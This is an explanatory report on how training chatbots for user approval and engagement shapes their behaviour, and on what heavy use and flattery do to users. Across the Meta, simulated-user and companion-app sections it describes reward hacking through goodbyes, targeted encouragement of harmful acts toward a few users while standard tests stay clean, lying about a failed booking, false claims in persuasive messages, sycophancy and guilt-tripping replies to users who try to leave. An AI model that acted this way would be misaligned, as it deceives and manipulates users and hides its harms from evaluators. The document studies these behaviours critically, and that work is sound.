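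Users put a heart on only about one response in a thousand. Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which responses would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users gave hearts in live tests. Meta could therefore use the score to reject a version before any user saw it.

The team then trained three versions of a chatbot based on Llama 3, Meta's openly available language model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and differed only in the weight on hearts. In the live test, users sent each version at least a million prompts.

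| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent gain was small in absolute terms, from about 1.0 heart per thousand responses to 1.3. The loss of helpfulness was large by comparison, at least as scored by the model Meta used to measure it. The chatbot also became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

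People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to end conversations by saying goodbye. In one exchange it kept wishing a nice day to a user who was typing gibberish. Exploiting a flaw in the reward like this is called *reward hacking*. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

A company that wanted long conversations would have disliked this result. Training a model for either approval or engagement can reduce the other. Chai similarly found that star ratings did not predict well how long people would keep talking.

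### Meta's engagement-trained characters

A separate Meta project aimed to increase engagement itself. Users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger can create AI characters and talk to them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of the model behind those characters, releasing the last in April 2025. The stated goal was to improve two measures. Engagement breadth is roughly the average share of days on which a user engages at all, and depth is the amount of engagement per user among those who do.

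In training, the main reward came from a model of trained annotators' preferences, and Meta asked those annotators to pick the more engaging of two responses. Meta also compared each new version with the old one in a seven-day A/B test, typically giving each 10 percent of traffic. Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch in July 2024 improved engagement. One of them raised engagement breadth by 8.8 percent and depth by 11.2 percent.

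Version 12 was the exception. On conversations from real users, the reward model preferred version 12's responses over the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, an unusually large margin. On conversations from Meta's internal testing, version 12 won only 43.7 percent of the time. In the live test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9 percent. Training had pushed the model towards responses that the reward model overrated, and it was using far more emojis. The team decided to keep such win rates below 65 percent in future.

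Meta's engineers also considered using thumbs-up ratings as a direct reward but decided against it. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common, so a model trained to predict those ratings favored flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this with the problem OpenAI had reported. The ratings also favored long answers over short clarifying questions. The engineers therefore used predicted thumbs-up ratings only to help select example answers for training.

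The characters improved in some ways that users would probably welcome. The share of test responses that broke the character's instructions fell from 26.6 percent in an early version to 5.8 percent in version 8. Later versions also refused fewer harmless requests. But version 7 scored 50.5 percent on a standard mathematics test, compared with 68.0 percent for the general-purpose model it came from. The team checked responses for safety, but its measures of success didn't include how users felt after a week of talking to a character.

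Nie and colleagues cite companion apps, including Replika and Chai, as evidence of demand for such characters. This partly supports the idea that an early profitable use influences later products. But Meta had been ranking posts by predicted engagement for years before it built chatbots, so it had little need for Chai's example to think of using that metric.

### Can a model learn to target a few users?

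Meta's live tests report averages, which could hide serious harm to a small group. Researchers can't ethically train a chatbot to harm vulnerable people, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues used simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with a small Llama 3 model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its responses, and the researchers repeatedly trained it on those ratings.

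In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved when it supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging them to do it. In another setting, users asked a chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

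Most real people wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a group of users in which only 2 percent would. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from details of their character and encouraged only them to use drugs, giving everyone else ordinary advice. This maximizes ratings because each group gets the response it prefers.

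Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original. A developer who checked only average scores would have missed the problem.

The researchers tried two remedies, with mixed results. They first added ordinary safety training data, up to three quarters of the total. The therapy chatbot did better on the standard tests but remained almost as harmful. They then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about its failures and learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

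Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would. They also described the 2 percent as gullible or overdependent in text the chatbot saw, although the result held when they removed this hint. They got similar results with larger models from Google. If some real users do give ratings like these, a chatbot trained on ratings can learn to identify them, and a company's averages won't necessarily reveal it.

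### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, asked whether competition for approval has similar effects outside conversation. They had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Twenty simulated people with different personalities chose between pairs of messages. The researchers then trained each model on the messages most of the audience preferred. In the version of the method shown here, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons.

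| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading or false messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Another reported 80 deaths from a bombing when the news article said at least 78.

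The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation on social media, is an increase from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of Qwen's posts. In the same task, Llama won more contests while becoming more truthful, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. El and Zou's summary makes the elections result look neater than it is, because it pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with increases in disinformation and populism that they measured in Qwen.

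In a check of one result, real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent, close to the simulated audience's 55.9 percent. This suggests the gain in persuasiveness was real, but the check didn't test whether people would have minded the false claims if they had known about them.

### Does the revenue model matter?

Training on human ratings could produce sycophancy as easily at a charity as at a company. Researchers knew about the problem well before OpenAI's update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

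Shapira and colleagues provide the best evidence for this objection, from experiments that involved no engagement metric or A/B test. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They then scored the responses with publicly available reward models. On 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the responses that agreed scored higher on average. For those questions, they also had a chatbot write several answers and kept the one with the highest score. The more answers the chatbot wrote, the more often the one they kept agreed with the user.

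So sycophancy can arise without a commercial motive. But on the other 60 to 70 percent of questions, the reward models favored correction, and the same selection made agreement rarer. Since human ratings don't always favor flattery, a developer's choice of raters, questions and weights could make a difference.

Users may be worse raters than paid staff for this purpose. A user judges an answer to their own question, which a paid rater rarely does, and may share the mistake it contains. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models trained on users' ratings will be more sycophantic, but haven't tested this. Williams and colleagues add that a chatbot gets information about its user during a conversation but usually has none about a paid rater, so it can adapt its flattery only to the user. OpenAI's experience fits both arguments, though its update changed too many things at once to confirm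 either.

Paying raters doesn't solve the problem if the company asks them the wrong question. Meta, for example, paid annotators to judge which response was more engaging. A developer can also correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues show that subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that endorse a false belief can stop training from making such answers more common. In the earlier example, a penalty of one point would keep the rate of agreement at 20 percent. But it is hard to build a detector that reliably recognizes these answers, especially when the agreement is only implied.

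A company's business affects how much it wants to make such corrections. Meta chose hearts partly because they predicted retention, and OpenAI's engineers kept using a signal that had made GPT-4o more popular. These records connect training to user growth but not to one source of revenue, since Meta made its money from advertising, while ChatGPT carried no advertisements in April 2025 and charged its subscribers a flat fee. An extra visit to ChatGPT therefore earned OpenAI nothing directly, although someone who came back every day was presumably more likely to subscribe or renew.

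Demand from developers, OpenAI's first paying customers, is an even weaker explanation, because nothing suggests that they asked for models trained on ChatGPT users' preferences. Saving money is a more general reason to use those preferences, because any company, whatever it sells, has to pay professional raters but can get ratings from its users for free.

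## What heavy use and flattery do to users: studies of 2025 and 2026

Training a chatbot for engagement harms users only if whatever keeps them talking also makes their lives worse. People use a good tool often, so heavy use alone isn't evidence of harm. In experiments, flattering advice has made people less willing to apologize, and manipulative replies have kept them in the chat after they said goodbye. But those experiments were too short to test whether such designs lower wellbeing, and several trials of companion chatbots found that talking to one made people less lonely.

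### ChatGPT's heaviest voice users

In spring 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked papers on the emotional use of ChatGPT. One of them, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports a survey of people who talk to ChatGPT aloud. Power users were those who, on at least one day, ranked among the top 1,000 users by number of voice messages. In November 2024, 1,743 power users and 2,333 people from a random sample of voice users answered.

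The two groups gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority of each group held these views. The survey may have missed some of the people who relied most on the voice feature, because it was an optional pop-up on the ChatGPT website and the feature was at first available only on phones.

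The researchers also used language models to check over three million conversations for signs of emotional use, such as pet names or expressions of affection, without anyone reading the conversations. Most of the roughly 6,000 power users they examined rarely or never showed any given sign. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

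### A month of assigned conversations

The second paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), describes a randomized trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Only 981 finished. Each person was randomly assigned to text, a voice with an engaging personality, or a voice with a more distant, professional one. Each was also randomly assigned to have personal conversations (such as reflecting on a treasured memory), practical ones (such as learning to budget), or open-ended ones. Each of the nine resulting conditions had about 109 people.

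Questionnaires measured four outcomes:

| Outcome | Scale | Participants who used ChatGPT longer reported |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | more loneliness |
| Socializing with other people | 0 to 5 | less socializing |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | more dependence |
| Problematic use of the chatbot | 1 to 5 | more problematic use |

On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the month than at the start, but they also socialized less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT caused either change.

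The links in the table are correlations, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may both become lonelier and use ChatGPT more. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which accounts for lasting differences between them but not for events during the month. A participant who began one point higher on the loneliness scale finished about 0.88 points higher, other things being equal. By comparison, the strongest effect of conversation topic on the link between daily use and an outcome had a coefficient of 0.05.

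Most participants also used ChatGPT very little. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. It seems unlikely that so little use made many people lonely, but the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

The random assignment of voices is better evidence about design. Phang and colleagues report that, among people who used ChatGPT for equal amounts of time, those who used either voice were less lonely, less dependent and had less problematic use than those who used text. With longer use, though, people who used the distant voice socialized less and had more problematic use than people who used text. People who had personal conversations were lonelier but less dependent than those who had open-ended ones, and these differences faded with longer use.

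These results don't suggest that an engaging personality is harmful in itself. However, comparing people who spend equal time on ChatGPT could hide the harm that critics of engagement targets worry about. Suppose an engaging voice makes people 0.05 points less lonely at any given amount of use, but also gets them to talk for five extra minutes a day, and each extra minute makes them 0.02 points lonelier. Overall, they would be 0.05 points lonelier (0.10 − 0.05), but the equal-time comparison would show only the benefit. The engaging voice with open-ended conversation was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users. Average use was so close to the minimum that this effect probably made little difference for most participants.

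### Advice that takes the user's side

Flattery is easier to study because researchers can assign it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, the models' rate was 48 percent higher than that of people, who endorsed the action 39 percent of the time. (The paper's summary gives the difference as 49 percent.)

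The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing only posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases. In one example described by The Decoder, someone had hung their trash on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their trash home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

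On a third set of 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature, the models endorsed the act in 47 percent of the answers that either endorsed or criticized it. A typical model gave such a clear verdict on only 1,432 of the statements, so it endorsed about a tenth of the full set, which is still a lot.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where most readers had blamed them, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, they described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship.

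| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right, after endorsement rather than criticism | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, though half a point on a seven-point scale is still substantial for one short conversation. In letters to the other person, 75 percent of participants who had been criticized apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had been endorsed. A friendlier tone did not change these judgments, and neither did telling people that the reply came from an AI, although they then trusted it less.

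Participants also rated the endorsing replies higher in quality and trusted the chatbot more. In the live chat and the first imagined experiment, they were 13 percent more willing to use it again for similar questions. A developer that selected models by return visits could therefore favor the ones that make users less willing to apologize. These experiments are the most direct evidence that a design can both raise engagement and harm people, although they measured what participants intended to do, not whether they came back.

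The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people less willing to apologize and how much from criticism making them more willing. In the live chat, some participants may have been right about their conflict, in which case their reluctance to apologize isn't a harm. A preference after one conversation may not last. Users in OpenAI's trial liked the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but many complained about its flattery within days of the full release.

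### Companions that resist a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Two people judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty for leaving, ignoring the goodbye, or hinting at something the user would miss.

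| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's best-known figure, 37 percent, is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers it to 31 percent. Users said goodbye in only 11.5 percent of real conversations on Flourish and 23.2 percent on Cleverbot, an older chatbot, but in over half of the longest conversations. The users who talk the most are therefore the most likely to encounter these replies.

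The ranking doesn't follow what the companies have said about their goals. Chai, which has openly optimized for engagement, had the lowest rate of manipulative replies of the five, while Replika, whose founder said it didn't try to maximize engagement, had more than twice that rate. The ranking doesn't neatly follow the companies' sources of revenue either, since PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising. The audit also can't show that anyone designed the replies to keep users. On Character.AI, for example, users write the characters, and some may have wanted a clingy one.

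To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies, assigned at random. Participants could then leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Companion's reply | Extra seconds in the chat | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
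| Ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.23 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 |
| Begs the user not to abandon it | 42 | 0.93 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| "Grabs" the user by the arm | 63 | 1.59 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 |

All five replies kept people in the chat longer. The paper's headline figure of "up to 14×" more engagement applies only to the number of messages. The most effective reply increased time in the chat about sixfold, which was less than a minute and a half.

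The extra engagement came from curiosity among people who received the hint and from anger among many of the others, not from enjoyment. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had replied at least once more. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43 percent the person was polite. One participant replied "weirdo..." to the companion that grabbed their arm. All of these replies would count as engagement in a company's statistics.

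Training on such statistics could make the problem worse. If a company rewarded replies that drew at least two more messages, much as Chai did in 2023, its reward model could learn to favor the hint, because the hint drew well over two messages on average while an ordinary farewell drew fewer than two. Chai's low rate in the audit suggests that this doesn't always happen.

In a final experiment, the same tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app. These effects were strongest for the begging and coercive replies. A company that depends on renewals therefore has a commercial reason to avoid them, especially if it tracks retention as well as the number of messages. None of these experiments measured participants' wellbeing.

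### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the company's first estimates of how many users may be in serious trouble. In a given week, about 0.07 percent of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 percent showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap. At 400 million weekly users, a number ChatGPT had passed early that year, these percentages would mean about 280,000 and 600,000 people.

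The estimates could be far off. OpenAI acknowledged that when a condition is rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 200 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of everyone else would flag 180 real cases and 500 false ones. That is about 0.07 percent of users, but only about a quarter of those flagged would be real cases. The estimates could also be too low, because a detector can't find people whose messages don't reveal their symptoms.

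When OpenAI had psychiatrists, psychologists and other doctors rate ChatGPT's answers in sensitive conversations, they agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Recognizing an illness from typed messages, without examining the person, may be at least as hard. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* also reported that experts worry more broadly that chatbots can encourage dependence and reinforce harmful thoughts, particularly in people with a history of mental illness.

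Even a perfect count wouldn't show that ChatGPT caused these problems. Any group of several hundred million people includes some with psychosis or mania, and people in distress may seek out a chatbot. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, we would need to know how often the same symptoms occur among similar people who don't use it, or whether they become more common when OpenAI changes the model.

### Trials that found benefits

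The best evidence that companions help people comes from experiments on loneliness. De Freitas, who led the study of goodbyes, also worked on *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), which found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the research, adds that the companion did better than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-focused assistant. Participants felt less lonely largely because they felt heard. In one of the studies, people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week.

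The review also describes a six-week study in which researchers assigned some college students to use a wellness companion app. Those students improved in emotional and general wellbeing compared with students who didn't get the app. The study was longer than most and measured wellbeing directly. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* covers similar evidence for a commercial companion.

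Other trials have been less encouraging. In one, daily texting with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen person. The comparison may have favored the human pairs, because they had met briefly beforehand and the chatbot may not have retained earlier conversations. Another trial randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day or to play word games. After three weeks, the chatbot had made no significant difference to users' social health or relationships.

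General advice may also do less good than users expect. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a 2025 study in which people readily followed personal advice from AI but their wellbeing didn't improve.

These results are compatible with the findings on manipulative goodbyes, since a person can feel less lonely after a conversation and still dislike the companion's tactics for prolonging it. Researchers also tend to test companions they have built themselves or apps designed for wellness, so the benefits may not carry over to products that companies have tuned for engagement. The wellness app in De Freitas's audit, for example, produced no manipulative goodbyes.

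### Following companion users for months

Studies that follow people for longer have found more signs of harm, but the people in them chose for themselves whether to use a chatbot. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed over 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year. In each survey, 26 to 30 percent said they used chatbots socially, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated in the next survey.

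The order of events makes it less likely that loneliness simply drove the use, but something else could have caused both. The finding also came from a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected. Folk and Dunn called their analysis exploratory and urged caution.

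Stanford researchers surveyed Character.AI users and studied the chat logs of those who agreed. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that wellbeing was lower among people who had few social contacts and sought emotional support from chatbots. According to *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, only 12 percent of those surveyed gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51 percent described their chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner. It also reports a correlation of −0.47 between wellbeing and using the app mainly for companionship. The link is fairly strong, but unhappy people with few friends have more reason to want a companion in the first place.

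A study of Replika users tried to address this problem by comparing their Reddit posts with those of similar groups who didn't use it. Over time, Replika users wrote more about relationships but also showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than the comparison groups. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* calls this causal evidence. That seems too strong. The researchers also interviewed 18 companion users, who often said they had started during loneliness, grief or a breakup. People going through a breakup may get worse for a while with or without Replika, and a comparison group matched on older posts wouldn't necessarily be going through one.

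*Living with AI Companions* (2026) may explain why short and long studies differ. It found that sustained companionship predicted less interaction with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. A companion could relieve loneliness at first but still do harm over a year if it takes the place of friends. To test this, researchers would need to randomly assign people to use companions and follow them for many months.

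### Which harms the designs cause

Randomized experiments support two causal claims. A chatbot that endorses people's behavior makes them surer they are right and less willing to repair a conflict than one that criticizes it. Manipulative replies to a user's goodbye keep people in a chat after they have tried to leave, without making it more enjoyable. Both effects harm users, but researchers measured them within a single session, and neither is the same as a lasting loss of wellbeing.

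So far, studies have linked heavy or companion-like use to loneliness, reduced socializing and emotional dependence, but have not established that it causes them. Randomized trials have more often found that companions relieve loneliness or make no difference. OpenAI's data on signs of psychosis and attachment are even weaker evidence of harm because they are counts without a comparison group.

No published experiment has compared the long-term wellbeing of people using an engagement-trained chatbot and people using the same chatbot without that training. Companies are well placed to run one. Chai's 30-day test and Meta's seven-day tests already assigned different models to random groups of users, and could have included a few questions about sleep, friendships and mood. Anderson and colleagues point out that companies rarely measure such outcomes, partly because the effects take time to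 appear and are hard to turn into a training signal.

Detecting rare harms would take far larger studies. If 0.07 percent of users develop signs of psychosis or mania, a trial with 981 people would include fewer than one case on average. Lawsuits describe individual tragedies that followed long conversations with chatbots, but we can't use them to estimate how often a design causes one.

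## Attempts to change the target, August 2025 to December 2026

On August 4, 2025, OpenAI announced that it didn't judge ChatGPT by how long people used it. Three days later it replaced GPT-4o with a model that flattered users less. By October the company aimed to raise the number of daily users by 5 percent, and the head of ChatGPT was complaining that the safer model wasn't connecting with people. ChatGPT became less sycophantic than it had been in spring 2025, but OpenAI kept trying to get more people to come back.

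### What OpenAI said it was optimizing

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people finished what they had come to do. It said less time in the product was often "a sign it worked". But it also said it paid attention to whether users returned each day, week or month.

Counting minutes and counting return visits can rank users differently. Someone who asks ChatGPT a few quick questions every morning for a month is active on 30 days and may spend an hour on it in total. Someone who talks to it for six hours every Saturday is active on four days and spends 24 hours. A company that switched from counting minutes to counting days would care more about the first person, so OpenAI described a real change. But the change offers little protection against flattery, because users had also come back more often to the sycophantic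 update of April 2025.

OpenAI connected the target to its revenue, writing that people would "decide to subscribe for the long haul" if ChatGPT really helped them. Netflix's executives had made the same argument about monthly fees ten years earlier.

In the statement, OpenAI said ChatGPT would suggest a break during long sessions, and when someone asked whether to leave a partner, it would help them think the decision through without giving a verdict. More than 90 physicians had helped write criteria for judging long conversations. OpenAI also said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it didn't name any of those measures. That spring, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, which is closer to wellbeing than a thumbs-up is, but not the same.

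### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI called GPT-5 "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o and removed the menu that had let people choose older models. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes two kinds of complaint. Some people had lost a working routine, or suspected that ChatGPT was sending their questions to cheaper models. Others felt they had lost a friend. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, one user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

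Within days Altman restored subscribers' access to GPT-4o and called its sudden removal a mistake. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), he wrote that the company would "watch usage" when deciding how long to keep older models.

Replika had given in to similar protests in 2023, but OpenAI conceded less. GPT-5 remained the default for ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, and only paying users could switch back to the previous model.

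Outside tests suggest that the new default was an improvement. Kirgis and colleagues ran simulated 20-turn conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5 and rated the intensity of praise and sycophancy in each reply, with a maximum of 3. In ChatGPT itself, the average rating fell from 1.66 for GPT-4o to 0.78 for GPT-5 (Klem and Peters 2026, *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*). Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better at recognizing mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. An MIT lab also found it much improved in simulated crises, but weak at responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots (Hill and Valentino-DeVries).

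### Two code oranges and a code red

OpenAI declared a "code orange", an internal emergency, twice in 2025. In the spring the emergency was sycophancy. In October it was growth.

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, announced the second one to all employees. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he wrote of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo, and one of its goals was to increase daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't say how OpenAI planned to reach that goal or whether it did.

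At about the same time, Altman said that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Users could now choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly". OpenAI said that month that it had cut the rate of replies that broke its mental health guidelines by 65 percent. OpenAI was adding safeguards while trying to increase use, and the two aims didn't always conflict.

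Altman declared a "code red" on December 1, 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares 'code red'* (2025) reported that OpenAI would delay other projects to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personalized. Advertising was one of the delayed projects.

The same memo contained Altman's call for better use of "user signals". *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reprints the fullest account, by Schechner and colleagues in the Wall Street Journal. Altman's example of success was to be "at the top of things like LM arena". LM Arena is a public website where visitors ask two models a question and pick the answer they prefer. GPT-4o had once set records there, but Gemini 3 had just overtaken OpenAI.

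That goal fits badly with OpenAI's promise in its August statement to look beyond whether people liked an answer in the moment. A vote on LM Arena records almost exactly that, because the voter usually hasn't acted on the advice yet and nobody asks them again a month later.

OpenAI replied that it balanced user feedback with expert review and safety systems, and that it had adjusted its training to keep that feedback from having too much influence. This may well be true, and a small weight on user preferences wouldn't necessarily produce flattery. But OpenAI hasn't said how large the weight is, so outsiders can judge only the models' behavior.

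### Retiring GPT-4o

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said it was doing so because only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day and newer models had some of the qualities people liked in it.

The 0.1 percent figure understates demand for GPT-4o, because only people paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to find it in a submenu for every new chat. If 5 percent of daily users were paying, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose GPT-4o. Estimates of the absolute number also vary. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates about 100,000 people a day, while *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report published by To Vima, says it could be hundreds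 of thousands.

According to the same report, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. They also expected opposition to its removal. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, and some users tried to build their own copies through OpenAI's API, which still offered the model. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona who credited GPT-4o with talking him out of suicide, called its removal "evil".

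This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement, which the August protests had delayed by six months. Business customers kept access to the model in their customized chatbots until April 3 (OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

OpenAI deliberately kept some of GPT-4o's character in later models. It said that feedback from GPT-4o's fans had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. The next version, GPT-5.3 Instant, "directly reflects user feedback" on tone and conversational flow, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Users who turn up the warmth have at least chosen it, unlike those who got flattery by default in April 2025. But people who want constant validation are probably the most likely to turn it up.

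### How sycophantic are the newer models?

The most detailed independent test of 2026 compared the same companies' models in the consumer app and in the API that developers pay for. Klem and Peters used 1,000 posts from the same Reddit forum as Cheng and colleagues, again all by writers whom readers had blamed. They recorded whether each model's reply validated the writer, softened its criticism, or accepted the writer's account. They also described each of 1,000 disputes from both sides and counted how often a model told both people that they weren't at fault.

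| Model | Sycophantic responses in the app | Through the API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

These figures pool all four measures and overstate the problem, because softening a criticism can be ordinary tact. Telling both sides of a quarrel that they are right is harder to defend. ChatGPT did this 24 percentage points more often in the app than through the API. DeepSeek did it less often in the app, in 43 percent of disputes compared with 82.3 percent through the API.

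Developers buy the API mostly to build products, while the apps serve people who want answers and also someone to talk to. We'd expect the gap at three of the four companies if each company tuned its product to its customers. But apps also add hidden instructions and safety systems, and Klem and Peters couldn't tell which of these caused the difference. They also didn't test the companies' newest flagship models.

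In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) examined whether sycophancy had changed over time. They sent 54 models from eight companies the same 60 messages, each stating a decision and which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The first few models were somewhat less sycophantic, but sycophancy had not changed significantly since 2024.

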